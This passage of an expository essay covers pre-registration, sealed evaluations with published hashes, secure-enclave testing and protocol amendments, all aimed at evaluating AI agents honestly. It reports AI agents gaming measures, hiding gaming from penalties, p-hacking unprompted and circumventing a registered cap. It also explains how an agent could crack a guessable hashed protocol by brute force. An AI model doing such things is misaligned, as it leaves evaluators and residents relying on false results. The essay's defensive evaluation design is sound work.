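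Agents also learn faster than people do. Jacob's estimates of the gain in Chicago grew over four years, possibly because teachers became better at preparing pupils for the test. Chen and colleagues' agents tried hundreds of methods in days. Schools can reuse a style of question for years before it stops working, but evaluators of agents should decide when to replace a measure based on how many attempts the agents have made rather than how much time has passed.

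The threat of losing their licences restrains doctors, and most also want their patients to get well. A developer can imitate that threat by penalising an agent for gaming during training, but this works only on gaming that someone detects, and may teach the agent to hide the rest. An instruction not to cheat may be the closest thing an agent has to a professional norm, and it only partly worked in Roth and colleagues' tests. Human norms also vary between individuals, so a large organisation usually contains someone who objects or talks to a researcher, as Kentucky's teachers did, whereas a hundred copies of one model may all use the same trick. However, an evaluator can read an agent's complete log, and school inspectors have no equivalent record of what a head teacher does.

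Most of these studies caught gaming by comparing people who had a reason to game with people who didn't, such as autocracies with democracies, or places where pollution was monitored every sixth day with places where it was monitored daily. AI agents may not offer that comparison, because every copy sees the same scores and shares what it learns. But an evaluator can create one far more easily than a government can. The city could run two separate groups of agents on simulated appointments, tell one group which weeks it will check, and tell the other only that checks will occur. If the first group's service is better in the announced weeks than in the rest, the city will have measured how its agent responds to inspection before any resident depends on it.

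## Evidence on fixing the evaluation protocol in advance

Even when nobody games a measure, analysts can mislead by picking the outcome or calculation that looks best. Fixing the protocol in advance removes that choice.

Suppose a redesign of the city's advice service changes nothing, and the city compares it with the old service on 20 independent outcomes. Each comparison has a 5% chance of showing an improvement by luck. The chance that none does is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so there is a 64% chance that at least one looks like a success. If the city had named a single outcome beforehand, the chance would have been 5%.

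The city could also name all 20 outcomes and demand stronger evidence for each. With a false-alarm rate of 0.25% per outcome, the chance of any false success is again about 5%. But readers can insist on this only if they know there were 20 outcomes. An analyst can produce 20 outcomes from little data, for instance by calculating four measures in five ways each. Those results would overlap, so the chance of a false success would be below 64%, but still well above 5%.

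P-hacking is trying one analysis after another until a result is statistically significant. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) cites studies in which AI systems running whole research projects often p-hacked without any human telling them to.

### Heart trials before and after registration

The most striking evidence for pre-registration comes from medicine. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had registered their outcomes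 on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov before publication.

Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than the main one. If the researchers could have chosen the main outcome afterwards, about half of the 25 could have reported a success, close to the rate before 2000.

However, other things also changed around 2000, and Kaplan and Irvin say their study can't show that registration caused the decline. They ruled out one other explanation, that later trials compared new drugs with better alternatives, because about 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods. But ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for any new treatment to add a benefit. The Institute also took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones.

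Kaplan and Irvin's tables suggest two more reasons for caution. First, 10 of the 17 early successes were on intermediate outcomes such as blood pressure, weight or artery width, which later trials seldom used as their main outcome. This doesn't explain the whole decline. By a rough count, among trials whose main outcome was death or a clinical event such as a stroke, 7 of 14 early trials succeeded and 1 of 21 later ones did. Second, 18 of the 25 later trials were first funded before 2000, and Kaplan and Irvin checked only that researchers registered before publication. Some may have registered when the trial was well under way, so it is unclear how much registration constrained them.

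### Comparing the report with the plan

A registered plan restrains researchers only if someone compares it with what they publish. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) made this comparison for every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. They looked for outcome switching, in which a report drops planned outcomes, adds new ones, or swaps main and secondary outcomes.

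| What they checked in 67 trials | Result |
|---|---|
| Planned main outcomes that the report presented correctly | 76% of 97 |
| Planned secondary outcomes that the report presented correctly | 55% of 818 |
| New outcomes that the report did not declare as new | 365, or 5.4 per trial |
| Trials with at least one discrepancy | 58 (87%) |

Goldacre and colleagues counted openly declared changes as correct, so these figures cover only undeclared ones. They didn't examine whether the changes made treatments look better. They cite an earlier review that included eight studies of this question, which found that switching favoured significant results in half of the trials.

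They also sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. All five journals had endorsed guidelines that require researchers to declare such changes, but they published only 23 of the letters, and two rejected every letter. A public plan and an official rule were therefore not enough without someone willing to enforce them. Each trial took between one and seven hours to check. A city with only one evaluation could easily spare that time, and it should have someone outside the project do the check.

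### Registered Reports and detailed plans

Some psychology journals offer Registered Reports, where the journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish the study before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports with 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

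A 96% success rate is too high to fairly represent what psychologists tested. Even if every hypothesis were true, studies with an 80% chance of detecting a true effect would succeed only 80% of the time. With the same 80% chance and a 5% false-alarm rate, a 44% success rate would mean that about half of the hypotheses were true, which is much more plausible.

Registered Reports remove both the researcher's incentive to p-hack and the journal's preference for positive results, and the comparison can't show which matters more. Researchers also choose the format themselves, and may prefer it for risky ideas or for repeating a study they doubt. If so, some of the gap comes from the questions they asked.

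Registration is much less effective if the plan is vague. In *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) collected 15,992 test results from randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals. They conclude that registrations often contain no analysis plan, or too little detail to restrict what researchers do with the data. In an earlier summary, Brodeur and Cook report no meaningful difference between registered and unregistered studies overall, but significantly less p-hacking in registered studies with a complete analysis plan. Careful researchers may be more likely to write complete plans, so the plans may not explain all of that difference.

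A complete plan for the city would specify the survey question, the day the survey goes out, which residents it covers, how to handle people who don't reply, how to calculate the score and what score counts as a pass. Writing only "we will measure satisfaction" would leave the plan vague.

### A retracted success story

Findings from pre-registered studies should also be easier to repeat. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, researchers repeated studies from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018, and the results held up for about half of the papers. *High Replicability of Newly-Discovered Social-Behavioral Findings Is Achievable* (Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, 2023) seemed to show that better methods could improve on this. According to UC Santa Barbara, labs at four universities spent six years discovering and repeating 16 new findings, using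 pre-registration and large samples. Protzko and colleagues wrote that their high replication rate justified confidence in these methods.

The journal retracted the paper in 2024. Jessica (2024), in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, quotes the retraction notice, which lists a "lack of preregistration for measures and analyses supporting the titular claim", although the paper had said that these were pre-registered. According to the notice, the researchers also selected outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data. Jessica, a computer scientist who reviewed the paper for the journal's investigation, looked for the pilot studies' registrations and found only a handful.

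The retraction removes what looked like strong evidence that pre-registration works, though it doesn't show that pre-registration fails. It also shows that a claim of pre-registration needs checking even when it comes from experts in the practice, since several of the researchers were prominent advocates of it.

### Pre-registration when an experiment takes minutes

Unlike a medical researcher who registers a trial before it starts, someone testing a language model can know the result before registering the experiment. They can run it a hundred times in an afternoon, find a version that gives the desired answer, and then register that version. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) warns that this search can become routine and largely invisible because extra runs are now so cheap. It offers a template that covers the additional choices AI experiments involve.

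Thomas and colleagues propose a way to restore the missing uncertainty:

1. The researcher settles the whole procedure using current models.
2. The researcher registers the procedure, along with a precise rule for which future models are eligible.
3. When a company releases the first eligible model, the researcher runs the registered procedure on it and reports the result.

The researchers tested this on two tasks where they knew the right answer. In one, language models judged whether a human or an AI had written each of 100 scientific reviews from 2020. The reviews predate widely available chatbots, so the AI-written share should be zero. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries and chose the day with fewer calories, which should be the later day about half the time. The researchers tried 11 combinations of instructions and settings on 20 models. They counted a combination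 as a successful hack if it raised the result at least 3 percentage points above the correct value, then checked whether it would also have worked on the next model.

The hack failed on the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews (74%) and 32 of 44 for the diaries (73%). In the part of the study that Thomas and colleagues pre-registered, 6 of 7 hacks failed. The method detected real effects about as well as repeating the test on the same model. The average wait for a new model was about two weeks.

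In the diary test, the hacks carried over to a new model in 27% of cases. A model guessing at random would pick the later day at least 53 times out of 100 about 31% of the time, so the researcher's search had gained almost nothing once the model changed. But that threshold is too low for a real evaluation, because random guessing meets it so often. Thomas and colleagues chose it to make small manipulations visible, and note that a 5% false-alarm rate would require 59 out of 100.

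The city could use the same idea if a language model grades its advice letters. Someone could reword the grading instructions until the new letters score higher than the old ones. To prevent this, the city could register the instructions and have a model released later do the grading.

Reporting standards have begun to cover pre-registration too. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) covers tests of whether AI models could help people make chemical or biological weapons. It requires developers to state which results would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also say whether they registered that interpretation beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes a question about whether the people who built an evaluation publicly registered its design before they finished building it.

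### A sealed evaluation, step by step

A sealed evaluation commits the evaluator without telling the agent what to aim at. For the city, it could work as follows.

1. The city writes down the measures, the records behind each one, the sample, the dates, the treatment of missing cases, the aggregation rule and the pass mark. It also names its fairness criterion, so that nobody can choose a convenient one later.
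2. It tries the protocol on last year's records and repairs whatever breaks.
3. It freezes the file and publishes a cryptographic hash of it, with the date.
4. It gives the file, the survey questions and the scoring code to a third party with no stake in the agent's success, such as a public auditor.
5. The agent does its work. The city freezes the agent's final redesign before anyone opens the file, so that nobody can adjust the redesign to suit the measures.
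6. The third party opens the file once, anyone who wishes checks the hash, and someone other than the agent runs the scoring.
7. The city publishes the protocol, every result, and a log of every deviation with its date, reason and effect on the verdict.

*LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) proposes a similar procedure for comparing language models. Organisers would hide even the type of task until developers had submitted their models. They would then run every model with the same software and release everything afterwards. People who write the tasks couldn't enter models. Cruz and Aji haven't run such a contest yet, and they warn that a small set of secret tasks may reflect the committee's tastes more than the models' general ability. The city would run the same risk if it sealed only two or three measures.

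### Committing to a secret with a hash

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. Anyone who applies it to the same file gets the same string, but changing a single comma produces a completely different one. No one knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same string, so if the city alters its protocol later, the new file's hash will not match the original.

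There is also no practical way to recover an unpredictable file from its hash, so the city can publish the hash on its first day without revealing the protocol to the agent. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes this kind of commitment, which someone posts now and whose contents they reveal later. Ordinary pre-registration publishes the plan itself, so it can't keep the measures secret.

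A plain hash can leak a short or predictable protocol, because an agent can hash its guesses and see whether one matches. Suppose the city fills in a standard form by choosing three of ten known measures, one of four aggregation rules and a pass mark from 1 to 100. That allows 120 × 4 × 100 = 48,000 protocols, which a computer could test in well under a second. If the city adds a random 40-digit number to the file before hashing it, the agent would also have to guess that number, which is infeasible.

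A hash proves that a file hasn't changed, but not that it was the only file. An evaluator could publish hashes of 20 different protocols and later reveal only the protocol with the best result, which would bring back the 64% problem. So the city should list all its commitments in one public place and say which evaluation each belongs to. An evaluator could also withhold a protocol that produced an embarrassing result, so a third party should hold a copy.

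Researchers already use parts of this procedure. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) reports the SHA-256 hash of the 77,516-byte plan for its fourth study. The researchers registered the plan under embargo with the Open Science Framework, a public research archive, which recorded the date and kept the contents private until publication. An embargo is simpler than a hash alone, but people have to trust the archive to keep the plan secret.

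### When the third party is a machine

The third party might leak the material, and an AI company may not want to hand its model to an outside evaluator. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to avoid both problems using a secure enclave, hardware that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. Before sending anything, each side checks a signed hash of the enclave's software. The company then sends its model, the evaluator sends the test, and the enclave releases only the overall results.

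In the first trial, evaluators ran private safety tests, including some from the industry group MLCommons, on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Trask and colleagues explain that the secrecy holds unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer collude. Google supplied both the model and the cloud service, so the evaluators relied mainly on the chip manufacturers, which is still better than relying on Google's promise alone.

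Other projects would make it easier to prove which test produced a score. *Attestable Audits* (2025) uses similar hardware to link the hash of a test's inputs to the hash of its outputs. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) describes a planned sealed mode in which developers can't read the expected answers but the testing software can check answers against them.

An enclave suits a test made up of computer files. It would be less useful to the city, whose most important measures involve residents, caseworkers and bank records, so a human auditor would still have to collect the data.

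### What the agent can still do

Pre-registration restrains the evaluator. Whether it also hinders the agent depends on what the agent knows.

| How the city sets its protocol | Can the evaluator pick a flattering analysis? | Can the agent aim at the measures? |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses it after seeing the results | Yes | Only by guessing |
| Publishes it before work starts | No | Yes |
| Seals it before work starts | No | Only by guessing |

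The "No" entries assume a detailed plan and someone who checks it. Even then, if the city publishes a plan to survey residents after each appointment, the agent can send the survey after a friendly conversation, and the city would honestly report an inflated score.

*Explore or Confirm?* (2026), a study of how AI agents divide noisy measurements between testing new candidates and re-testing old ones, contains a small example. The researchers registered a cap on repeat orders, but in trial runs the agents got round it by ordering new candidates, most of which weren't viable. The researchers withdrew the cap before the main run. Without the trial runs, they would have had to either keep a useless rule or break their commitment to it.

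A sealed protocol prevents the agent from reading the rule, but a trick that also happens to raise the sealed measures will still succeed. Sealing also doesn't stop anyone from tampering with records before the file is opened, so the city would have to protect the records separately.

### Repairing a bad measure midway

The main drawback of a fixed protocol is that the evaluator may discover a fault after committing to it. For example, the auditor may learn after two months that the city's sealed check misses residents who collect their money in cash. Keeping the check could lead the city to reject a good redesign, but if the city can change the check whenever it likes, the commitment does little to constrain it.

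Even a little freedom to change the protocol can make a method that should fail much more likely to pass. Suppose a method must pass four measures, its true score on each is below the pass mark by one standard deviation of the measurement error, and the errors are independent and normally distributed. It has a 0.06% chance of passing all four by luck. If the city may drop one measure after seeing the scores, the chance rises to 1.4%, about 22 times as high. The rule for amendments therefore has to depend on what each party knows.

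| When someone finds the fault | What the city could do |
|---|---|
| Before the agent starts | Correct the protocol and publish the new hash beside the old one |
| During the work, before anyone sees results | Let people who don't know how the agent is doing amend it, with a date and a reason |
| After the results are out | Report the original verdict first, then the corrected one, and label the correction as late |

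If the fault is a bug in the scoring software, Cruz and Aji's rule that organisers should disclose it, repair it and rescore every entry seems right. Repairing it for only one entry would let the organisers choose whom to help.

Recent AI studies have used several such rules. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) kept its plan and amendments in one append-only document and froze each amendment before the runs it covered. One amendment replaced a random comparison that almost never met the condition it was supposed to test, so keeping to the original plan would have wasted the experiment. *What Does a Harness Repair?* specified in advance that the researchers could switch the graphics card and its software once, before the first replication run, and that any later switch would stop the study. They made the one permitted switch.

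Some deviations from a plan are unavoidable, and the best an evaluator can do is disclose them. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) planned to recheck 200 failed runs, but its archive contained only 106, so the researchers rechecked all of those and reported the change. *IatroBench* (2026), which tests whether language models leave out important medical information, includes a table comparing each registered analysis with the one the researchers ran. The table shows that they never ran a planned check of one automated scoring method against physicians, so readers can decide to trust those scores less.

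*When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) logged 147 amendments to its original plan, each with a verification record, and kept every negative result. However, readers have to work through all 147 to learn how far that plan still constrained the researchers, and COMPare's experience suggests that few journals would do so.
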